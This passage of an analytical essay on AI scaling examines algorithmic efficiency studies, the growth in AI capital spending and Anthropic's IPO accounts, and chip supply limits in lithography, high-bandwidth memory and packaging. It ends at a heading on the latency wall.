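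Transformer: reducible loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

C is training compute. The Transformer's larger exponent means its loss falls faster as compute grows. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute to match the loss of a Transformer trained on about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as much to match one trained on about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Setting the two formulas equal shows that this multiple grows roughly as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute more than doubles it.

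The fitted curves put the gap at about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives a somewhat lower range of 10- to 50-fold for large models. By contrast, undoing the smaller changes that researchers made to the Transformer after 2017 left the exponent almost the same, at 0.089, so those changes should help a big model about as much as a small one.

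For a typical notable model of 2023, trained on 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct the total gain over an LSTM as

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The Transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain. Dividing compute between model size and training text in Chinchilla's proportions instead of Kaplan's adds a 3.7-fold gain, and this change also helps more at large scale. All other changes together add a 2.6-fold gain. Because the gains multiply, the team assigns credit in proportion to the logarithm of each one, which gives the first two changes 88% of the total. Over the eleven years from 2012, the combined gain averages 2.1-fold a year. The 2024 study's 22,000-fold total would average about 2.5-fold a year over the same period.

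If this is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of inventions was the growing benefit of two of them as compute budgets rose. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. When modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the model on each word, are trained with successively more compute, their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold. Someone training models with only 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained about 20-fold from a decade of better algorithms, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law.

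The estimated size of the total gain is less certain than its main sources. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. The reconstruction for 2023 extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25%, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, can lower the total from 3,360 to 485 or raise it to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in each case.

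The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs. The figure for Chinchilla was calculated on the assumption that developers had been following Kaplan's advice. The study did not test training text or reinforcement learning, and it stops at 2023. It gives good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, but much weaker evidence that the same is true of the methods developers have found since then.

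### How much of the gain comes from data

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the part that Gundlach's team left out. Patel and Han collected a publicly known model design and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on the combinations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different collections of text can't be compared.

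At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2025 training text improved efficiency 12-fold over the 2019 text, and the 2025 design improved it 3.7-fold over its predecessor. Together they improved efficiency about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57 times a year, which is again less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

Small experiments probably overstate the gains from better data and understate the gains from better design. A small model has limited capacity, so removing poor text helps it a great deal. A frontier model can absorb poor text and may run short of training data if a developer filters too strictly. Much of the work on design went into stopping very large training runs from breaking down, and small experiments don't measure that benefit. Patel and Han also note that most of their datasets are selections from the same web crawl, which developers can't keep improving forever.

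Epoch AI points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data, including better text and reinforcement-learning environments, could have contributed a lot to that improvement, whereas algorithms that help only when compute grows would have contributed little.

### The evidence from released models

Experiments can control what changes between one model and the next, but only at small sizes. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, went the other way and analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure of performance was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted the equation

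ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

where y is the share of questions a model gets right, after a correction for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer. By this equation, ten times the compute raises a model's score from 50% to about 69%. The period term is the efficiency that models released around the same time have in common, and the developer term is what one company's models have in common. The remainder is peculiar to each model.

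Dividing any of these terms by 0.79 converts it into powers of ten of compute. The period term rose by 0.69 between the first part of the data and the last, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. Efficiency differed much more between developers. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and the most efficient companies used theirs about 61 times as efficiently. Even within one company, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as models near the bottom.

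At the frontier, compute mattered most. From Meta's Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (84.6%), the log-odds rose by 2.5. In the equation, compute adds 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer 0.3, while 1.3 is subtracted because GPT-4.5 did worse than predicted from its compute. By a related calculation, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of frontier performance to compute. Below the frontier, however, the compute that major developers needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold.

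The frontier result depends on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI hasn't published the figure, so the paper uses an outside website's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even a hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have required less, so the estimate is probably too high. If the true figure were ten times lower and the rest of the equation stayed the same, compute would account for about 2.1 of the 2.5 instead of 2.9, which would still be the largest part.

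When the researchers left out the models with such estimates, compute again made the largest contribution. But the exact shares from that version aren't reliable, because the listed contributions add up to 1.2, while the scores of the two models compared imply a rise of 1.8.

The 7.5-fold figure can't be turned into a yearly rate with any confidence. The period term is 0.70 for the middle of the data and 0.69 for the end, which means that all the shared progress came early. The field is unlikely to have stopped learning in 2024, so probably either later improvements ended up in the developer terms and the remainders, or the mix of models changed.

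Some of the "secret sauce" may be compute used to train other models. Microsoft, near the top at 60.5, makes the Phi models, a well-known example of training on synthetic text. The compute counted for a small model excludes the compute used to train the larger model that wrote the text. Under the same accounting, a developer that buys or generates excellent data looks like one with excellent algorithms.

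Relying on a single benchmark is less of a weakness than it seems, because the team repeated the analysis with a test of competition mathematics. Compute still explained 73% of the best model's performance, while the estimate of shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold. But both tests have short answers that a computer can check, so neither shows much about long tasks.

The end date matters more, because reasoning models have since taken over the frontier, and GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with what was probably a smaller training run. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, and when the team added the ten in its data, frontier progress depended less on compute. The result describes the years when developers mainly made pre-training larger well, but it is a poor basis for predicting that 80 to 90% of later progress will come from training compute.

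Mertens and colleagues also checked whether the benefit of compute had changed over time, as it might if algorithmic gains depend on scale. The estimates rose, but by less than their margins of error, so they don't support the idea that recent algorithms help more at larger scale. This is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues, who found little scale dependence among the changes made to Transformers after 2017.

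### Experiments and new ideas

Even an algorithm that helps at every scale takes compute to find. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small models but fail in large ones. Conversely, training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, but such training works very well in larger models. Researchers therefore have to run some of their tests at close to full size, and these tests need more compute as frontier models grow.

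There is little public evidence on how much compute goes to experiments. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. A final training run costing $200 million, the figure in Epoch AI's illustration of GPT-5's economics, would be 4% of that, and five such runs would leave 80% for other work. Some of that work would not strictly be experiments, such as generating synthetic data and training models that were never released. But the experimental budget is probably still much larger than the budget for any one released model.

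A standard way to connect experiments with progress comes from the economics of growth. In words, the rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves depends on how much experimental compute researchers have and on how far they have already come. In symbols,

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experimental compute. The exponent λ measures how much faster researchers find ideas when they run more experiments. If λ is below 1, doubling the experiments yields less than twice as many ideas, perhaps because some experiments duplicate others. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a constant amount of experimental compute improves efficiency by the same percentage every year, but if β is above zero, that percentage shrinks as A rises.

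Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth of efficiency, which varies as E^λ / A^β. It stays constant only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast. In this steady state,

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

with growth measured on a logarithmic scale. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort. Suppose experimental compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. The ratio is then ln 3 / ln 4, or 0.79. If efficiency really grows tenfold, as Ho guesses, the ratio is 1.7. Published estimates of the returns to software research, which use a similar equation, also fall on both sides of 1.

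If spending stopped growing, experimental compute would rise only 1.4-fold a year as chips improve. With a ratio of 0.79, efficiency growth would eventually fall from threefold a year to 1.3-fold (1.4^0.79).

The slowdown would be gradual, because researchers would still have a large stock of compute. If β is 1, efficiency would be growing about 1.9-fold a year after one year and 1.4-fold a year after four. A smaller β would spread the slowdown over more years.

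The size of the fall depends on how fast experimental compute has been growing, which nobody outside the companies knows well. OpenAI expected to spend 1.8 times as much on research compute in 2025 as in 2024. Allowing for better chips, that would buy about 2.5 times as much compute. If experimental compute grew at that rate and efficiency tripled, the ratio would be 1.2, and efficiency growth would settle at 1.5-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold.

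The equation leaves out researchers' own time and talent, and what AI systems might add to them. It also assumes that all efficiency gains come from research. If part of the historical gain came from using the Transformer at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues believe, then experiments achieved less than the equation assumes and the true ratio is lower. That part of the gain would also slow as soon as compute growth slowed, because it doesn't depend on an accumulated stock of experimental compute. The 63% yearly gain over LSTMs depends on training compute growing about fourfold a year. With 1.4-fold growth, it would drop to about 12%.

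## How long can spending on compute keep growing?

Spending has been the largest source of compute growth because budgets can rise much faster than chips can improve. Gundlach and colleagues and Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending accounts for 69 to 79% of the growth in compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. AI budgets also started small, so they had plenty of room to grow.

Spending on compute cannot grow faster than the economy forever. It would take a larger share of the economy every year, and AI would then have to compete for savings, equipment and construction workers with everything else people want.

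### When spending would reach 5% of US output

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on lasting assets such as chips and buildings. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta own much of the compute that AI developers use. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capex at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year.

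Suppose that US output is $32 trillion in 2026 and grows 5% a year, including inflation. The midpoint of the companies' plans, $730 billion, is then 2.3% of output. If capex keeps growing 1.84-fold a year, its share of output after n years is

2.3% × (1.84 / 1.05)ⁿ

This gives 4% of US output in 2027 and 7% in 2028, so 2028 would be the first full year above 5%. The four companies passed 1% in 2025. Fitzgerald's figures imply that they spent about $250 billion in 2024, or 0.9% of output. On the same trend, they would spend a fifth of output in 2030 and more than all of it in 2033.

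The comparison overstates AI's share of the US economy, because the companies also build abroad and buy things unrelated to AI. Over a third of Amazon's capex in the third quarter went to businesses other than its cloud division. But the total also omits large buyers such as Oracle and SpaceX. Neither correction changes the dates much, since halving the starting figure would delay the 5% mark by only 15 months.

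A single developer's spending is lower but has been growing faster. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, 382% more than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Annualized, that is about 0.12% of US output. At the same growth rate, its spending would reach 1% of US output around the start of 2028 and 5% a year later.

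Anthropic hasn't signed contracts for anything like that. *Anthropic-IPO*, a 2026 article on the German site finanzen.net, puts Anthropic's payment commitments at about $901 billion. Of that, $452 billion falls due by the end of 2030, including $71 billion in the year to September 2027. The other $381 billion due by 2030 averages $117 billion a year from late 2027, or about a third of 1% of output. Anthropic can sign more contracts, and has been doing so quickly, but its existing ones point to a roughly threefold rise in spending over several years.

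### Plans for 2027

Most forecasters expect slower growth in 2027. Amazon has said it will spend "meaningfully more" that year, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, also expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion, a 37% rise. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America's estimate for the large cloud companies goes up to $1.163 trillion, which would be about 59% more than the four companies plan to spend in 2026.

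The research firm TrendForce expects the combined capex of nine companies, four of them Chinese, to grow 60% in 2027, to over $1.5 trillion, after growing 106% in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. SpaceX plans to increase its capex faster, from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which cites the Financial Times.

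If spending grew 1.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar improved 1.4-fold, the compute that companies buy each year would grow about 2.1-fold. Frontier training compute has been growing four- or fivefold a year. A developer can increase its compute faster than the industry does by taking a larger share of what the industry builds, but not indefinitely.

### What the accounts show

Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026 in its Form S-1, the prospectus US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) gives the figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) describes the third-quarter figures as unaudited. US rules require an audit of the full-year accounts in a prospectus but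 not the part-year ones.

OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. Its revenue figures come from a source who told Reuters what the company had told investors, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Full-year accounts, audited |
| Anthropic revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Part-year, no audit required |
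| Anthropic operating loss, first half of 2026 | $0.7 billion | Part-year, no audit required |
| Anthropic revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Unaudited |
| Anthropic operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | Unaudited |
| Anthropic net loss, third quarter of 2026 | $23.3 billion | Unaudited |
| Anthropic commitments, mostly for compute | about $901 billion | Unaudited |
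| OpenAI annualized revenue, October 2026 | $50 billion | Reported by a source |
| OpenAI annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $70 billion | Company projection, reported by a source |

The cloud companies' quarterly results are unaudited too. Anthropic's net loss includes a $21.9 billion accounting charge. Some investors hold notes they can exchange for shares, and the notes become more valuable when Anthropic does. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss for Anthropic, even though it pays out no cash. The operating loss is a better guide to whether the business covers its costs.

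### From capability to revenue to compute

When a developer releases a better model, it gains customers, and existing ones use the model for more of their work. Revenue rises, which leads investors to supply more capital. The developer uses both to reserve more compute, some to serve customers and the rest to make the next model. Anthropic has to order compute for customers it doesn't yet have because, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), it usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

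The loop has worked well for Anthropic so far. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It fell to about $1.71 in the third quarter. Demand had exceeded the capacity Anthropic had booked, so the company bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices.

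Serving customers is very profitable. In the first half of 2026, it cost Anthropic $2.4 billion, while revenue was $16.3 billion. Most of the compute went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) infers from the accounts that at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. A developer therefore has to earn enough from its current model to pay for research on the next one.

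Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity. In the first half of 2026, fees to partners and marketing took about 19% of revenue. To cover those costs and the compute, Anthropic would need revenue of

$103 billion / (1 − 0.19) ≈ $127 billion a year

before it paid any salaries. Its third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year, so it needs to nearly double. That isn't a stretch for a company whose revenue rose 47% in one quarter. But if competition halved its prices, Anthropic would have to sell almost four times as much.

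The calculation is different for the cloud companies because they own the equipment. About 65% of Google's recent spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which last around six years, and the rest went to data centers, which last seven to 40 years. If the data centers last 20 years on average, the assets lose about 12.6% of their original value each year. An investor who also wants a 10% return needs to get back about 23% of the original outlay each year, after electricity and other running costs. For $1 trillion of capex in 2027, that is roughly $230 billion a year.

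The same test applies to money already spent. In the third quarter of 2025 the four companies were spending about $455 billion a year on capex, which would need to bring in about $103 billion a year. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue has since risen 103%, to $30.7 billion a quarter, and Amazon's 39%, to $46 billion. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that revenue at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rose 48%, to $33.2 billion a quarter. Together these increases add about $157 billion a year, which is more than the $103 billion needed.

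The investment passes the test if running costs are no more than about a third of the new revenue. This check is rough, since some cloud growth is unrelated to AI and the companies use part of the equipment in their own products. But it suggests that the 2025 spending was roughly worthwhile. It is a much weaker guide to 2027, when spending will be more than twice as large.

### The case that revenue is keeping up

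Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than 12 times its level a year earlier, while its compute costs were nearly five times as high. Customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) reports that the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, partly because of the timing of payments.

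Cloud companies also have a lot of future business under contract. 中财网's *北美云厂商Capex激增拖累现金流 但AI订单2.5万亿锁定长期增长* (2026), a Chinese news item that summarizes a broker's research, reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have $2.5 trillion in undelivered orders, up $160 billion in a quarter. The broker regards the strain on cash as temporary, because companies pay for data centers before they can sell the capacity, and revenue should catch up as more capacity comes into use in 2027 and 2028. Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow more than 40% in each of those years.

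### The case that it is not

Some of the orders come from AI developers that can't yet pay for them out of revenue. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, presumably part of the $2.5 trillion. Some suppliers also invest in their customers, which can make demand look stronger than it is. Google and Amazon are investors in Anthropic, and when Anthropic sold shares privately alongside its stock market listing, the buyers were all technology companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

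Anthropic's costs are also more rigid than its revenue. Customers who pay by use bring in 79% of its revenue and can cut back at any time. Two customers provided about a fifth of its revenue in the first half of the year. But some of its long-term compute contracts require it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. About a quarter of its commitments offer some protection, because they either allow it to withdraw or depend on conditions that have not yet been met.

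The clearest sign of strain on the cloud companies is their falling free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capex. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' total for the past twelve months at $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, Google, Amazon and Meta all spent more cash than they took in. AI answers are also hurting Google's older business, because searches that produce them earn less from advertising.

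Investors were alarmed when the companies announced these results. The four lost about $900 billion of market value in a day, and Alphabet accounted for more than half of the loss.

### Debt and investor confidence

Companies whose cash doesn't cover their capital spending have to borrow or sell shares. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is seeking $95 billion.

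Bank of America forecasts that the largest companies will have capex of $1.163 trillion in 2027 and a cash shortfall of $163 billion, which implies that they would generate about $1 trillion themselves. They could therefore stop borrowing and still spend more than in 2026, provided they paid no dividends. If investors lost confidence, the companies' spending would grow more slowly but might not fall. However, investors could also stop funding the AI developers that rent the companies' data centers, and then the $1 trillion would shrink too.

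Weaker companies would be in trouble sooner. By July 2026 S&P had cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above junk, and many funds refuse to lend to companies rated junk, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI chips, fell more than 30% in October. AI developers depend on such suppliers. Anthropic has told investors that it may not receive all the computing capacity it has contracted for if its partners can't raise the money to buy chips, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

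Investors' confidence can also change quickly. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. After a sharp fall in technology shares on 5 November, some were considering a valuation of $1.1 trillion. Two weeks later, Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in what WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) calls the biggest listing in history.

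### Longer waits for larger budgets

Money also takes longer to turn into compute as budgets grow. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho set out this argument for Epoch AI in 2025, with estimates of how long a developer must wait at each level of investment:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
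| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho expect investors to increase spending in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns from each stage before paying for the next. If the compute takes longer to arrive, so do the returns, and every stage lasts longer. In an economic model called GATE, the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, but Edelman and Ho call this result dubious. Nobody knows what returns such a sum would earn. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

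Their example is OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, its compute would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. Their best guess is that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the time needed for the next 2.2-fold increase, which moves the date to around 2035. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale, so each step takes about a third of a year longer than the last, and the delays accumulate. If the first step takes a year, the second takes about 1.3 years, the third 1.7 and the fifth 2.4.

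The estimate is sensitive to the length of the extra wait, which Edelman and Ho aren't sure of. At one point they give it as eight months and suggest it could be as little as four. With a four-month wait, the same calculation gives a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2032. They also mention that xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, when one or two years would have been normal.

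So far developers have reacted to longer waits by ordering earlier, without stopping to check the returns. Some of Anthropic's commitments run to 2045, and Alphabet has promised suppliers $924 billion in future purchases. This has kept spending rising quickly but made mistakes more expensive. Suppose a company expects its revenue to double every year and orders compute to match. If revenue grows only 1.5-fold a year, it will be 25% below plan after one year and 76% below after five.

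Microsoft cut its planned capex for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Edelman and Ho point out that a developer can keep increasing training compute for a year or two after its total compute slows, by moving chips from other uses. Anthropic has little room to do this because at least 66% of its compute already goes to training, research and internal use. Moving all the compute that serves customers to those uses would give them at most 1.5 times as much as they have now.

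No developer has yet had to wait for chipmakers to build a new factory to meet its demand. If budgets reach hundreds of billions of dollars, chipmakers will have to start building factories four or five years before the chips are needed, based on revenue that AI developers have only forecast.

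## Can enough chips be made and used together?

The supply of AI chips is growing quickly but still falls short of demand. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. To sustain this growth, a few companies have to expand several kinds of factory at once. Developers also have to find ways to use more and more chips to train a single model.

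### From lithography machine to finished chip

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory builds transistors in layers. Chipmakers draw the finest patterns with machines that project extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, according to IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026), and export restrictions keep them out of China.

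ASML plans to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). It intends to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028, enough for about 110 machines that year. ASML expects demand to exceed its planned output in both years. Its next model will process 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, and upgrades can speed up machines already in use.

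The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates most of the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, called the gap between demand and supply "very big" in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC expects capacity for its newest manufacturing process, called 2-nanometer, to more than double in 2027, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). Its second Arizona factory should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and new factories in Taiwan and Japan for the older 3-nanometer process should follow in 2028. Developing a new process takes longer than building a factory. Wei puts the time from development to high-volume production at five to seven years.

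The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside it that deliver data fast enough to keep it busy. Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026) reports that the South Korean company SK hynix supplies almost half of the world's HBM and says demand is twice what it can deliver. Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026) reports that the company expects to sell about 25% more DRAM, the type of memory used to build HBM, in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the third. One of its plants should reach full output by the end of the year, so later growth will depend on other sites.

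High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, according to *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* in the newsletter upcurious. The newsletter estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's latest systems needs about 170,000 memory wafers but only 55,000 processor wafers.

The last step is advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. TSMC's version, CoWoS, is the industry standard. In July 2026 Wei said its capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", so he welcomed a rival method from Intel. Nvidia is also helping other packaging companies expand, through agreements worth almost $3 billion with Amkor and billions more with SPIL, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026).

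### Which step holds up the rest

A finished AI chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of these limits how many chips the industry can sell. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) argues that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has since become the main bottleneck. The note cites TrendForce estimates that the shortfall in CoWoS packaging capacity would narrow from about 20% to 10% during 2026.

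Wei's remark in July suggests that packaging was still a serious limit, but memory looks like the tighter one by late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to memory. A buyer's purchase commitments are better evidence of a shortage than a seller's forecast, because memory makers can charge more when customers fear running out.

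The forecasts for 2028 to 2030 differ on which step will be the bottleneck. SK hynix (2026) expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 because the newest processes are difficult and new plants take a long time to build. It also calls its output "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026), but that includes sales still under negotiation. Signed contracts cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

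ASML's forecast implies a shortage of lithography machines, but TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion because it plans with its equipment suppliers well in advance. Both could be right if TSMC gets the machines it needs and other chipmakers don't. Those chipmakers might include memory makers, since they account for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue, so a shortage of EUV machines could prolong the memory shortage.

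Customers may also be exaggerating how much they need. Wei told analysts that he believed each customer's forecast but not the total. TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centers so that its chips don't end up in storage.

### More chips and faster chips

The compute sold each year can grow because factories make more chips or because each chip is more powerful. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them than in the previous quarter, and their combined computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore about 21% more powerful, but that gain came from a change of product and isn't a trend.

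AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, with a factor of 1.35 from more efficient chips and 1.65 from higher production. If chips are still improving at that rate and the compute sold is growing 2.5-fold a year, production must be growing about 1.85-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, production then accounts for two thirds of the growth.

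AI chip production has been able to grow faster than factory capacity because AI chips started with a small share of the wafers. The four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's CoWoS and HBM in 2025 but only 12% of its advanced processor output, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in The Machine Behind AI's *Advanced Packaging*. Most of the remaining processor output went into other products, such as phones.

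If AI's use of these wafers keeps growing 1.85-fold a year while total output grows 1.3-fold, the rate ASML plans for its machines, AI would use about half of them in 2029, 70% in 2030 and all of them in 2031. After that, the number of AI chips could grow no faster than total wafer output. The starting figure is an estimate and total output may grow faster, but wafers could well replace memory as the main limit around 2030.

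A shortage would affect the total stock of chips more slowly than it affected sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that was standard in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so about 10 million of these were new. If yearly sales keep growing 2.5-fold, the stock will reach about 100 million by the end of 2027. If sales then stopped growing, the stock would still grow 1.6-fold in 2028 and 1.4-fold in 2029, provided owners kept their old chips running.

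### Why compute per dollar may improve more slowly

Shrinking transistors now brings smaller gains. TSMC's next major generation, A14, is due to enter volume production in 2028, about three years after 2-nanometer. It will fit close to 20% more transistors into the same area, whereas Moore's law would predict more than a doubling. At the same speed, A14 will use 25 to 30% less power, so it will do 33 to 43% more calculation per unit of energy, a gain of 10 to 13% a year over the three years. According to Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits to scaling, the energy efficiency of AI chips had improved by 28% a year since 2010. To keep up that pace, better chip design would have to supply the rest of the improvement.

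Lower precision has been one source of such gains. An H100 does about twice as many calculations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. But designers can halve the number of bits only a few more times before each number holds too little information.

Bigger packages will greatly increase FLOP per package, but they may hardly change FLOP per dollar, because each package will also contain much more silicon and memory. TSMC now makes packages 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine exposes at once and plans to reach 14 times that area by 2028, with room for up to 20 memory stacks, according to 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*.

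The growth identity uses a 1.4- or 1.5-fold annual gain in FLOP per dollar, but recent sales suggest a smaller one. Nvidia, which accounts for over 60% of AI compute by Epoch AI's count, increased its data-center revenue 2.1-fold over the past year. If the compute sold grew 2.5-fold, buyers got only about 1.2 times as much compute per dollar as a year earlier. This estimate is rough because the two growth rates cover different companies and periods, and Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment.

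Memory prices are part of the reason. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. Macquarie expects the price of high-bandwidth memory to more than double in 2027 and estimates that memory makes up about a third of spending on AI data centers, according to UDN's *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高 喊記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026). If all memory doubled in price and nothing else changed, an AI data center would cost a third more, which would cancel most of a 1.4-fold improvement in the chips.

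High prices needn't last, though, because much of what buyers pay is profit. SK hynix had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter of 2026, and Nvidia's gross margin was almost 75%. If supply caught up with demand, FLOP per dollar could rise sharply even if the chips didn't improve. For now, Nvidia is absorbing some of its suppliers' price increases and plans new prices for the fiscal year that starts in early 2027.

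### The latency wall

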